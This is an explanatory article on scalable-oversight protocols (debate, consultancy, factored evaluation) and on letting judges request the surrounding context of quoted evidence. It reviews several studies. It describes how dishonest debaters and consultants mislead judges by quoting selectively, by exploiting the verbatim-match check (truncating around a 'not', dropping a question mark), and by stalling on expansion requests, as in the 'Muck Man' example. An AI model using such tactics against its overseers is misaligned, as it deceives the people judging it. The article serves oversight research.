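# Letting judges ask for the surrounding context of quoted passages in debate and factored evaluation

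## Quoted evidence and judges who cannot read the whole text

In some schemes for overseeing AI systems, a judge, who may be a person or a model, decides a question about a long text without reading all of it. The judge relies on arguments and short quotes that better-informed parties select. A program can confirm that a quote matches the text word for word, but it is much harder to confirm that the quote is fair, meaning that a careful reader of the whole text would take it the same way. To help the judge tell whether a quote is fair, a protocol may reveal more of the surrounding text or the quote's position in the document, or it may let an opponent present neighbouring text alongside the quote.

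These schemes come from research on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Developers commonly train language models by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones will train a model merely to sound truthful. Overseers in that position need help from systems they have no particular reason to trust.

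### Debate, consultancy and factored evaluation

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two informed sides argue for opposing answers before a judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran it with language models over three rounds. In each round, both debaters saw the transcript so far and wrote their next arguments at the same time. After the last round, the judge read the full transcript and chose an answer. In an interactive variant, the judge could also comment after each round, for instance to ask for clarification. Debate relies on the assumption that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. Whenever a debater uses a misleading quote, the opponent knows the text and gains by objecting.

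Consultancy has no opposing debater who has read the text. One informed party argues for a single answer, which may be wrong, and the judge asks questions before deciding. Researchers use it mainly as a baseline for debate, and in the standard version the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst-case variant of training on human ratings, because the judge deals with a single expert who may be trying to deceive them. If a consultant's quote leaves out something important, only the judge, who has not read the text, can uncover it.

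Factored evaluation gives each step of an argument to a separate judge who does not see the other steps. One judge might decide whether two sub-claims, if true, support the main claim, while another decides whether a quote supports one of the sub-claims. The research organisation Ought tried this on arguments about movie reviews. The attraction is that no judge has to read much, but a judge who receives one quote and one claim sees neither the rest of the argument nor the rest of the source. In a 2023 update on its debate research, Anthropic chose the opposite arrangement, in which the judge evaluates one continuous transcript, with no tree of sub-claims and no single point to focus on. The company expected this to make the process less brittle but to make some questions extremely resource-intensive to resolve.

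Current models do not exceed human judges in every respect, so experimenters withhold the text from the judge to create a knowledge gap that stands in for the one between a future system and its overseer. Khan and colleagues used science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about long passages. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of those limited to 45 seconds did. A judge could not guess the answers from general knowledge, and the debaters had plenty of material for a plausible case on either side.

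The same team had first tried debate without hiding the text from the judge. When the debaters and judge were copies of one model with the same information, debate generally did worse than simply asking the model. Debate also brought no improvement when a weaker model judged stronger debaters. Hiding the text forced the judge to rely on the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call this restriction artificial and argue that the gap between judge and debaters should ideally come from differences in ability, such as mathematical or logical reasoning. This objection is fair for oversight in general, but it has less force for quotes and their context, because an overseer with too little time to read a long record faces much the same restriction in practice.

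In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, a model judge with no help answered 48% of questions correctly, a judge who read a debate about 76%, and a judge with the full story 92.5%. The gap of about 17 points between the last two is a rough ceiling on how much seeing more of the text could add in that setting. Kenton and colleagues found the same order on tasks of this type, and every judge model they tested did best when it had the article.

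### Matching a quote to the source

A judge who cannot open the text needs some assurance that quotes come from it. Khan and colleagues note that otherwise a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent an alternative story in which that answer is right, and the judge could not find out. They address this with a small program.

1. The debater, following an instruction in the prompt, puts a pair of tags around each passage that it presents as a direct quote.
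2. The program strips the punctuation from the quote and from the story, and puts both in lower case.
3. It searches the story for an exact match with the quote.
4. If it finds one, it replaces the debater's tags with tags that mark the quote as verified. If it finds none, it marks the quote as unverified.

The program ignores words that a debater puts in ordinary quotation marks without the tags. The judge is told to trust only verified quotes, though the model judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway. Anthropic had used a similar check, which marked a quote as unverified even when the debater had made a harmless copying error. Kenton and colleagues adapted the scheme of Khan and colleagues, giving debaters and judges a tool that checks whether a passage occurs in the article, and applied it to two tasks besides QuALITY.

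The check matters a good deal to judges' accuracy. When Khan and colleagues removed quotes and left only arguments, judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. With only the quotes, judges were much more accurate than with quotes and arguments together. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form, 81% also said they relied mostly on quotes. The improvement from removing arguments suggests that a debater on the wrong side owes much of its persuasiveness to what it says about the quotes, which a string match can't check.

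A verified label establishes that certain words occur in the text in a certain order. It does not establish that they mean there what the debater says they mean. Suppose that a story contains these two sentences:

> "I opened the airlock," Mara told the inspector. She was lying to protect her brother, who had been alone on the deck that night.

The question is who opened the airlock. The debater arguing for Mara quotes her words, "I opened the airlock", and the program correctly marks them as verified. The quote is accurate, but a judge who relies on it will answer incorrectly. The second sentence is the decisive context, which is the source text that would change a careful reader's view of what the quote shows.

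The matching rule still allows subtler versions of the same trick. A debater cannot delete a "not" from the middle of a sentence, because the remaining words would no longer match, but it can start the quote just after the "not", or take "Mara opened the airlock" out of "Nobody believed that Mara opened the airlock". Stripping the punctuation keeps honest debaters from failing over a stray comma, but it also erases the difference between a question and a statement. Under the procedure as described, a debater could quote "You opened the airlock?" with a full stop in place of the question mark and still receive the verified label. These cases follow from the rule; Khan and colleagues do not report whether or how often their debaters exploited it.

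They do report selective quotation on a larger scale. Their human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, and they read the transcripts and the relevant parts of the stories to find out why. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Often the consultant had quoted passages that made its answer plausible and avoided those that would have refuted it. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but when the consultant gave none, it was hard to tell whether the consultant was honest and had none to give or was dishonestly withholding it.

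An opponent helps, though less than one might hope. In 67% of the debates that were judged wrongly, the debater on the correct side contributed to the error by choosing quotes badly. Often this debater never used a passage in the story that plainly proved the right answer or disproved a rival claim. The counts do not separate missing passages right beside a quote from those many pages away, so they show that omission is a common source of error but not how many of these errors seeing the surrounding text would prevent.

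### Why protocols limit quotation

A longer quote can supply context that a short one lacks, but the total amount quoted needs a limit. Michael and colleagues observe that debaters with unlimited rounds could reveal the whole story and so remove the gap in knowledge that the experiment is about. In their debates at New York University, a debater's turn could hold 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotes, so the two debaters together could show about 1.8% of an average story in a round. The judge's score also fell slightly with every extra round.

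Limits also serve practical purposes. A judge has a reading budget, the amount of source text or time allowed for one decision, and this budget matters more when the source is a body of scientific literature than when it is a short story. Khan and colleagues capped transcripts at 900 words in both protocols, with 150 words per argument for a debater and 300 for a consultant, so that neither protocol had an advantage from showing the judge more text. They had also found that model judges favour longer arguments even when these are worse. Quotes count towards these limits because they are part of the arguments.

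In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) told their debaters to keep quotes under 100 words per argument, but did not enforce the limit. The limit would have changed little anyway, since the prompt set the same one for the whole argument, including quotes.

Anthropic set no fixed limit on how much of the passage its debaters could quote. The researchers instead monitored the amount of quoted material during training, and it stayed roughly constant. They would have penalised heavy quoting or imposed stricter constraints if the amount had risen dramatically or a debater had tried to quote the entire passage. This approach lets debaters quote at length where a point needs it, but someone has to monitor the quoting, and nothing limits in advance how much the judge will have to read.

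Under a fixed character limit, quoting context leaves a debater less room for evidence supporting its own case. In the story about the airlock, the opponent can correct the misleading quote by quoting the sentence that follows it, but that sentence is 80 characters long, nearly a third of a 250-character allowance. Lifting the limit removes this trade-off but doesn't ensure that anyone corrects the quote. In Anthropic's experiments, the two debaters never saw each other's arguments, so neither could respond to a particular quote, however much room it had.

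### Expansion, location and attachment

There are three moves by which a protocol can restore context without handing over the whole text.

- Expansion replaces a quote by a longer stretch of the source that contains it. The stretch then on view is the window, measured in characters.
- Location tells the judge where in the document the quote stands, for instance near the beginning or just after another quote, and need not show any further text.
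- Attachment lets the opposing side add source text next to a quote.

A judge who asks for an expansion or a location makes a context request. Attachment needs no request, because the opponent has read the source and decides when a quote needs more context and which words to add.

For Mara's confession, expanding the quote to include the next sentence exposes the lie, but a judge who has no reason to doubt the quote may never ask for the expansion. The location alone would not expose the lie, though it could show that the confession comes before some later discovery about that night. An attachment exposes the lie in 80 characters, provided that the opponent notices the problem and picks the right sentence. All three use the same reading budget, but in very different amounts, and the choice between them depends on how much of the decisive context each restores relative to the reading it adds.

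## Where the missing context lies

How much a move can restore depends on where the decisive context is in the document. It may be right beside the quote, in one other spot, or scattered in small pieces throughout the text. Sometimes there is nothing to find, because the debater's claim appears nowhere in the source.

Most of what a quote leaves out would not change a judge's verdict. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) propose that missing context is a problem in fact-checking only if adding it would change the verdict, and the same test applies to quotes. One of their examples is the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim seems complete, but a fact-checker who finds that Smith opposes healthcare regulation would wrongly call it false. Another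 claim does not name "the court" that halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency, but the omission does no harm because only the US Supreme Court fits. How complete a passage sounds is therefore a poor guide to whether it misleads, but a judge who has not read the source has little else to rely on.

The table below extends the story of Mara, who tells an inspector "I opened the airlock". The last three columns are inferences from how the moves work.

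| Where the decisive context lies | Example | Expansion | Location | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the quote | The next sentence reveals that Mara was lying | Helps if the window reaches that sentence | Rarely helps | Helps |
| Elsewhere, in one spot | Thirty pages later, her brother confesses | Helps only with a huge window | Helps if the order of events matters | Helps if the opponent may bring text from another page |
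| Spread over the document | Her gloves are dry, a guard saw her in the galley, and she does not know the door code | Shows one detail at most | Rarely helps | Helps only with room for several passages |
| Absent | The debater claims that Mara acted out of revenge, and the story gives her no motive | Has nothing to show | Does not help | Has nothing to attach |

### What changes the meaning of a sentence

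Computational linguists have studied how to rewrite a sentence so that it makes sense alone, a version of the problem in which nobody is trying to mislead. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) accept a rewritten sentence if readers can interpret it without context and it is true under the same conditions as the original in context. Their annotators examined thousands of Wikipedia sentences, of which about 30% needed no change. The annotators repaired more than 60% with small edits, such as replacing "their" with "the Croatia national football team's", and gave up on about 10%, often because the sentence belonged to a narrative or relied heavily on the few sentences before it.

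Quotes from stories and reviews probably fare worse. The researchers chose Wikipedia after a pilot study showed that news and literary texts were substantially harder, and they excluded plot summaries.

Fixing pronouns is the most obvious repair, but it is not enough. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (Deng, Chen and Vlachos, 2025) presents a system that splits a sentence and its paragraph into small units of meaning, picks out the units that a reader could misunderstand in isolation, and looks in the paragraph for units that explain them. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, 87.5% of the units the system flagged needed rewriting. The figure was about 65% for a program that only works out what pronouns and names refer to, and that program's rewritten sentences were also further from those of human annotators.

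For quoted evidence, the following changes of meaning matter most:

- A pronoun or a shortened name refers to someone other than the person the judge has in mind.
- The words belong to a different speaker. Metropolitansky and Larson note that grammar alone can leave this open: when a sentence reports that John praised his mentors, "highlighting the importance of mentorship", the last phrase may be John's point or the writer's comment.
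- The sentence holds only for a certain time or place, or under a certain condition. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, use the example of France's population, which is 64.5 million as of 2026 if one excludes the overseas departments. Systems that cut text into minimal facts tend to lose such qualifiers, and a debater can drop them by ending the quote early.
- The source only entertains the statement, as a hypothesis, a question or a view that it goes on to reject.
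- The words are ironic, or they suggest more than they state.
- A later passage reverses the statement, as when the narrator reveals that Mara was lying.

Two items on this list fall outside the definition that Choi and colleagues use. Their definition counts only the preceding sentences as context, so it misses a reversal in the next sentence. It also deliberately leaves out what a sentence implies beyond its literal content. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup and is told that its best result was reaching the 2018 final, the reply implies that it hasn't, but the rewritten sentence need not convey that. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, treats this as a limit of such methods, because a claim can follow logically from its evidence and still mislead readers, who infer more than the evidence supports.

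People and models can also quote out of context without intending to. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), human annotators checked answers that GPT-4 had assembled from word-for-word quotes. Only three of 1,383 sampled citations failed to support the answer, and in all three the quote was out of context. One answer about India's constitution quoted the statement "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right", which came from an exam question asking which of several statements were correct. The words just before and after the quote would have exposed the problem. We can't use this low error rate to predict the rate in debate, because the model had no stake in either answer. People who do have a stake have long quoted out of context, a practice known as *contextomy*. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (2023) defines it as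 quoting words out of context in a way that alters the speaker's intention, and cites earlier work that calls it a common tactic of political reporting.

A quote rewritten to stand alone, without its surrounding context, no longer matches the source word for word, so the judge would have to trust whoever rewrote it. Rewriting is also hard to do well. Two experts who reviewed a sample of rewritten sentences for Choi and colleagues found 78.5% of the human versions and 67.5% of the best model's versions sufficient and correct. Metropolitansky and Larson put inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A matching program could still verify the words outside the brackets, but not the additions.

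### How far away the context usually is

In ordinary text, most of what a sentence depends on is close by. The translation system in *G^2C-MT* (2026) selects earlier sentences to help translate the current one, and its choices cluster within ten sentences, with a long tail reaching 100 sentences back. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) deleted earlier sentences one at a time from English fiction and TED talks and measured how much harder the following text became to predict. Distance mattered most, and no particular position in the preceding text had a comparable extra influence.

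Prediction is only a rough measure of understanding. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) finds that a language model can predict most words from nearby text alone, even in government reports and book chapters, and warns that prediction-based tests may therefore obscure how well a model handles long texts. The pilot study by Choi and colleagues gives a closer measure of what readers need. Its annotators needed the full document for 10–20% of sentences.

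Some of this distant context sits in predictable places. Choi and colleagues found the page title crucial and section headings often necessary. *SPIRE* (2026), on retrieving evidence from structured documents, accordingly separates nearby sentences from titles, headings and table labels, which can affect the meaning of a sentence far away. In other cases, the missing context is a particular passage that could be anywhere in the document. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) gives a language model a usable test for these cases: would someone who had read only the later passage misunderstand it because a specific piece of information from the earlier one is missing? For quotes, the test must also check whether the earlier passage would be misunderstood without the later one, since a confession on the last page can undo a statement on the first.

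These findings favour short expansions, but they are about sentences that nobody chose to deceive a reader. A debater who knows that the judge can see a few hundred characters around each quote has a reason to choose quotes whose decisive context is further away. Short expansions will therefore probably help less often with misleading quotes than with ordinary sentences.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

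*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which Ought published in January 2020, gives the most detailed account of how quotes mislead judges. It reports an experiment in factored evaluation in which William Saunders and colleagues used film reviews by Roger Ebert.

1. An expert read a whole review and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident in a verdict on the claim, whether true or false.
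2. The same expert built an argument for the claim, true or false, out of subclaims and supporting quotes. Ought calls this structure a claim tree.
3. Another expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttal quotes against each step, for instance to show that a supporting quote was out of context.
4. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely the claim in it was to be true, given the quotes or subclaims offered for it.

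Every claim came in three versions. At depth 0 the judge saw only the root claim. At depth 1 the judge also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 characters of rebuttal quotes. At depth 2 the quotes supported subclaims, and a separate judge decided whether the subclaims, if true, established the root claim.

Ought made trees for 51 reviews and analyzed only the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. The root claim was true in 24 of these trees and false in 25. The judges gave 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2, where a tree had 4.2 steps on average.

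To combine the judgments, the researchers chose a percentile and a threshold. A step passes if the judgment at that percentile exceeds the threshold, so a low percentile lets the most sceptical judges decide. A claim is accepted only if every step in its tree passes. The researchers set both numbers after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to maximise recall (the share of true claims accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%.

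| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, not 49.)

Without quotes, the judges were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. Quotes helped, but less than they appear to in the table. Rejecting every claim would be right about 51% of the time, and the results depend heavily on how one combines the judgments. At depth 2, using the 1st percentile with a threshold of 29% gave a precision of 90% and an accuracy of 67%. Using the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% gave a precision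 of 60% and an accuracy of 59%. Using the median with a threshold of 75% also gave a precision of 60%, with an accuracy of 55%.

The experiment had other weaknesses, most of which Ought points out. Judges differed widely on the same step and tended to believe claims, including false ones. Some depth-2 judges saw more text than depth-1 judges, so a difference between the depths would be hard to interpret even if it were larger. Ought's own employees wrote both the claims and the arguments for them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how accurate factored evaluation can be. The team's tree-by-tree analysis of what went wrong, which used the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, is more useful. It lists nine false claims that judges accepted and twelve true claims that judges rejected.

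### Context spread over the text

Many of Ought's claims shared a pattern that the researchers express with two probabilities. Let *S* be a false claim, *q* a short quote in its favour and *t* the full text of the review. Then:

> P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6
>
> P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

A reader who has only the quote puts the odds at better than 3 to 2 in favour of the claim, while a reader who also has the review puts them at more than 9 to 1 against. The rest of the review must therefore shift the odds by a factor of at least 13.5, and a successful rebuttal has to produce most of that shift in 200 characters.

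Ought found that a short quote often could not give the judge enough context. In some cases a slightly longer quote, of perhaps 300 characters, would have been enough. A judge could plausibly have resolved these by asking for an extra 100 characters, which is a small request. In other cases the relevant context ran through the whole review, which might total 5,000 characters, and the judge would have had to read much of it.

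One such claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". "Kids" and "brats" could well mean teenagers, but the reviewer was using the words for immature people in their twenties. Various remarks in the review point to their real age, such as a mention that one of them is a college graduate, but Ought reports that these were hard to condense into a short quote. The mention of the graduate would not be enough alone, since a judge could suppose that one older person had joined a group of high-school students. Expanding either supporting quote by a sentence or two would not help much either if the clues to the characters' ages are elsewhere in the review.

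Evidence spread across a passage also harms the side telling the truth. Of the twelve true claims that judges rejected, six had evidence that was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without ever calling it that. No short quote from those paragraphs conveys their combined effect.

*A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) reports that single-turn debates did not help readers under a time limit answer questions about long texts. In a comment on the post, Beth Barnes, who had run human debates about a short story, wrote that the difficulty that mattered most in her debates was implied subtext. When the question is whether a story hints at something, debaters often do not know why they think it does. Their reading rests partly on prior expectations and partly on style and word choice, and they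 cannot always trace it to particular words. The honest debater may then be right but have no passage to point to.

Barnes's other difficulty concerns evidence made up of many weak quotes. The honest debater has to argue that, say, ten quotes each support a position slightly, and that their support adds up because they do not all repeat the same point. As a rough illustration, suppose that each quote multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 1.3. Starting from even odds, one quote raises its probability to about 57%, which would hardly move a judge. Ten independent quotes multiply the odds by almost 14 and raise the probability to 93%, which is about the shift that Ought's inequalities require. But if all ten derive from a single remark, the probability stays near 57%. A judge would need to see the ten quotes together and have some idea of how they are related, but a factored judge who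 receives one quote at a time can do neither.

### Evidence that the text does not contain

Ought's judges accepted nine false claims. The researchers attributed eight of these errors partly to judges overlooking the absence of key evidence, eight partly to excessive complexity within a single step, three partly to ambiguous or figurative language, and two partly to badly chosen rebuttals. Spread or ambiguous context was not the main cause. The categories overlap, so these counts do not isolate the effect of any one cause, but they suggest that choosing rebuttal quotes more skilfully would not have prevented most of the errors.

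One argument concerned a review of a film that China had banned. The root claim was that the reviewer was glad to see the film's political statement reach a global audience despite the ban. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of these subclaims establishes that the reviewer was glad about the political statement, and the reviewer was in fact glad about the film's artistic treatment of history. The gap is easy to miss, and the judges missed it. The opposing expert could not point it out, because a rebuttal had to consist of quotes and no sentence in the review mentioned what the argument lacked.

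In a case like this, a careful reader would change their mind after reading the whole review and not finding the missing statement, so no single passage is decisive. A judge who expands a quote sees more text without the statement but cannot rule out that it appears further on. Asking for contrary evidence does not help either if the source never discusses the point.

Ought suggested fixing this by letting rebuttals include claims in the opponent's own words, but had not yet tried it. The opponent could then write that nothing in the review links the reviewer's pleasure to the film's politics. A program cannot verify this claim by matching words, because the review could phrase the link in many ways. But if the claim is false, the other side in a debate can easily refute it by producing one passage that makes the link. If no such passage appears, the judge has some reason to believe the objection.

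This remedy works only when there is an explicit claim to object to. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but selects accurate evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance was the cause. Using a mathematical model, they show that a debater can convey a good deal about such a side issue by choosing among acceptable statements, and still win the debate. They did not test quotes, but a debater who selects passages from a long document has the same kind of freedom.

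## Asking for a quote to be expanded

A judge who asks for an expansion has to pick the quote, decide how much more to read, and recognise the decisive context when it appears. When a program holds the source text, the exchange works as follows.

1. The judge names a verified quote and records a credence, the probability that they currently give to each answer.
2. The program finds the quote in the source. If the same words occur in several places, it needs to know which occurrence the debater meant.
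3. The program returns a window with the quote marked inside it.
4. The judge reads the window and revises their credence.
5. The judge stops or asks for a wider window.

Khan and colleagues' verification program ignores punctuation and capitals, so to expand a quote it would have to recover the text as originally printed. Once the judge saw the original sentence, a debater could no longer pass off a character's question as a statement, even if the program added no surrounding text.

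If a judge decides as soon as a window changes their mind, nobody gets the chance to explain the new text. Michael and colleagues found this pattern in 8% of the debates that their judges got wrong, and suggest making judges wait at least one more round after such a change.

### How far to widen the window

One option is to widen the window in fixed steps, from the sentence to the paragraph to the chapter. The judge then always receives whole units, so nobody can end a window mid-sentence. However, the steps differ greatly in size. In fiction, a paragraph may be a single line of dialogue. If the quote already fills it, the request returns nothing new, and the next step may add thousands of characters.

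The other option is to double the window at each request. Let *w* be the length of the first window and *W* the length of the smallest window that contains the decisive context, with *W* larger than *w*. After *k* requests the window is 2ᵏ*w* characters long. The judge stops at the first window that is large enough, so the one before it was too small:

> 2ᵏ⁻¹*w* < *W*
>
> 2ᵏ*w* < 2*W*

The second line is the first multiplied by two, and it means that the final window is always less than twice as long as it needed to be. If the judge starts with 250 characters and needs 900, the windows are 250, 500 and 1,000 characters, and the judge reads 100 characters too many. In a bad case, the judge needs 1,010 characters and has to read 2,000. A judge who rereads the whole window each time still reads a total of less than 4*W* characters.

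Doubling also keeps the number of requests low. Starting from 250 characters, seven doublings cover a story of 27,700 characters, while adding 250 characters at a time would take 110 requests. A judge who can read *B* characters in total, and reads only the new text each time, is certain to reach the decisive context if *W* is at most half of *B*.

The guarantee assumes that the judge recognises the decisive context on seeing it and that the window grows equally in both directions. If the decisive context comes after the quote, half of the added text is on the wrong side, so it helps to let the judge ask for text from one side only. Extending each window to the nearest sentence boundary adds little text and avoids misleading cuts.

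### The New York University study

The main record of judges asking for expansions comes from sessions that Michael and colleagues held at New York University between February and August 2023. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The questions were about stories from QuALITY that averaged about 27,700 characters. The researchers kept only questions that readers with unlimited time had judged to require more than one or two sentences of context, so short expansions were less likely to settle these questions than to settle ordinary ones.

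In a debate, both sides wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the two debaters then took turns until the judge chose to stop. A consultant could write up to 1,500 characters per turn, including up to 500 quoted from the story. Both limits were twice a debater's, so that the judge could get the same amount of text per round in either protocol. The judge could write up to 750 characters per turn and gave a credence each time, which the debaters could see.

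The researchers had also piloted debates in which the judge could not intervene. Debaters could not tell whether they had refuted a point and sometimes argued it repeatedly, and nobody addressed judges' basic confusions. In the final protocol, judges could ask for anything, including more of the source, but they had to ask a debater or consultant rather than a program, and any text that person supplied counted towards their quote limit.

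| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| New quoted characters per round | 362 of 500 | 402 of 500 |
| Share of the story shown | 3.5% | 5.8% |

The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy partway through the study, when the group of participants had changed somewhat, although the difference remained significant after they allowed for variation between judges.

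Judges in consultancies saw more of the story (last row of the table) and still did worse, so more text does not help much when a consultant who may be dishonest chooses it. The researchers read the sessions with wrong verdicts and tagged each with one or more causes. The most common cause in consultancies was that the judge failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. This happened in 52% of the consultancies with wrong verdicts, which works out at 13 of 25. Debates had no equivalent category because an opponent could produce the evidence, though the honest debater often failed to use it well.

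During the study, the group held feedback sessions about what had gone wrong, and the researchers published the resulting advice. For consultancies, they recommend that judges push for a lot of evidence, and say it can help to ask for quotes to be expanded. The judge should name the quotes, with line numbers, and may also ask for parts of the story that the consultant has not covered. Having to explain the new text may force a dishonest consultant into a contradiction. For sessions with AI debaters and consultants, the researchers advise asking for the text around quotes already given.

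By contrast, the group warned that asking for evidence for the other answer might not work, and it advised dishonest consultants to reply that the story contained none. A request for expansion is harder to deflect this way because, unless the quote is at the very beginning or end of the source, there is text on both sides of it, and a judge who doesn't receive that text knows something is missing. These are rules of thumb from practised participants, and the researchers did not measure how much following them improves accuracy.

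### One quote over nine speeches

In one consultancy in the study, the judge was unusually persistent in following this advice. The story was "Muck Man", in which people have their bodies altered to survive on other planets and so become "changelings". The question was what the primary benefit of becoming a changeling is. The consultant defended the wrong answer, superhuman powers. The right answer was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences.

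In the first speech, the consultant quoted "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". The judge asked for an expansion to find out whether the words referred to labour. The consultant replied with quotes from elsewhere and a paragraph of prose about other characters. The judge asked again and received the nine words before the quote, which complete the sentence but show only that it is about "more bizarre planets". The consultant added that the whole paragraph was about changelings developing powers to suit their surroundings, and quoted three passages about such powers. This made the judge more confident in the wrong answer.

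Later the judge asked whether people usually wanted to become changelings. The consultant said it was always voluntary and quoted a rule that candidates must know the risks before they sign a release. That quote was accurate, but the text just after the original quote gives a different answer. It says that, unfortunately for the companies developing the planets, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". High pay attracted few people, and a law then allowed convicts to shorten their sentences by serving as changelings.

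The judge now asked for the text between the original quote and a later passage. The consultant supplied the sentence about the law and left out the two sentences before it. When the judge asked for the missing part by its position numbers, the consultant quoted the opening words about the companies and the sentence about pay, but skipped the seven words in between. The judge noticed, demanded the full text and got it.

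| Speech | Text supplied from around the original quote | Judge's credence in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 55% |
| 1 | The quote alone | 40% |
| 2 | None | 50% |
| 3 | Nine words before it | 30% |
| 4 | None | 45% |
| 5 | None | 25% |
| 6 | The sentence about the law | 35% |
| 7 | Two fragments, with a gap between them | 60% |
| 8 | The seven missing words | 90% |
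| 9 | None | 90% |

The consultant also supplied text from other parts of the story, so the passage doesn't explain every change in the table. In the eighth speech, for example, a quote about regenerating organs helped the judge see that regeneration and becoming a changeling were different. The judge said at the end that the consultant's "dodginess around the quotes" had counted against its answer.

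All the text the consultant held back comes within about 300 characters after the quote. A program could have returned it at the first request, and it would have fit within the consultant's 500-character quote allowance for a single turn. Instead, the judge waited until the eighth speech for it and at one point gave the wrong answer a credence of 75%. Michael and colleagues chose this transcript by hand and describe its outcome as atypical for consultancies. It is good evidence of how a consultant can resist a request, but not of how often persistence succeeds.

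### Text from a program or from a debater

A program has no stake in the answer and returns the same window to everyone. A debater can obstruct the request by choosing where the window ends, by delaying, or by answering in their own words instead of quoting. All three occur in the consultancy about "Muck Man".

It is not always clear whether a debater is obstructing or has run out of room. Another session in the same study concerned "The Cool War", in which a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. One debater argued, wrongly, that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the United States, and quoted his remark that "We favor any disturbance close to the United States". The judge asked for the whole section of the conversation, and the debater replied with quotes from later in the scene. The judge asked again, and the debater then said that the section exceeded the quote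 limit and supplied part of it. The section was 429 characters long and the limit was 250, so the excuse was valid, but the debater could have quoted the whole section over two turns by starting at the first request.

When the first debater stalled, the judge also asked the opponent for context, which a judge in a consultancy could not have done. The opponent pointed out that the conversation came before the Cubans' arrest and quoted a passage in which Pashkov plants an invoice taken from them. Even the truncated section fitted this account, since it shows him pocketing the invoice. The judge then chose the right answer, that Pashkov wanted scapegoats, with 99% credence.

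The study also included sessions with GPT-4, which was poor at supplying context. Judges often found it hard to get new quotes from the model, and 35% of the quoted material in AI debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% in human debates. These figures are for a model from 2023, so they are weak evidence of whether current models would comply.

Newer models may comply more skilfully and still not be neutral. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives its AI debaters reference sources and a judge who may ask questions, and its prompt instructs them to answer in whatever way best supports their own argument. This is reasonable for a debater, but a judge who asks for context will receive advocacy. If a program can hold the source, there is little reason to let a debater choose which surrounding text the judge sees, and the debater can still explain the text afterwards.

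### Judges who may ask questions, and judges who may not

Khan and colleagues gave judges a similar freedom in 2024, this time with language models as debaters. In their interactive debates, the judge could question either debater, and both debaters saw the questions. If the debater who had chosen a quote evaded a question about it, the opponent could quote the surrounding text.

Judges did better with both interactive and ordinary debate than with consultancy. Model judges were right 76% of the time after debates but only 54% of the time after consultancies, and human judges also did better with debate. The freedom to ask questions cannot explain this, because judges could ask questions in consultancy but could only read in ordinary debate. An informed opponent seems to have helped judges more than the chance to question a single expert. But the judges who could ask questions could ask about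 anything, so these results do not show how much requests for expansion helped.

The sessions were also short. With three rounds, a judge could get answers to at most two sets of questions. If the consultancy about "Muck Man" had ended after three speeches, the judge would have chosen the wrong answer with 70% credence. Extra rounds matter less when a program supplies the text, since the judge doesn't have to ask for the same passage several times.

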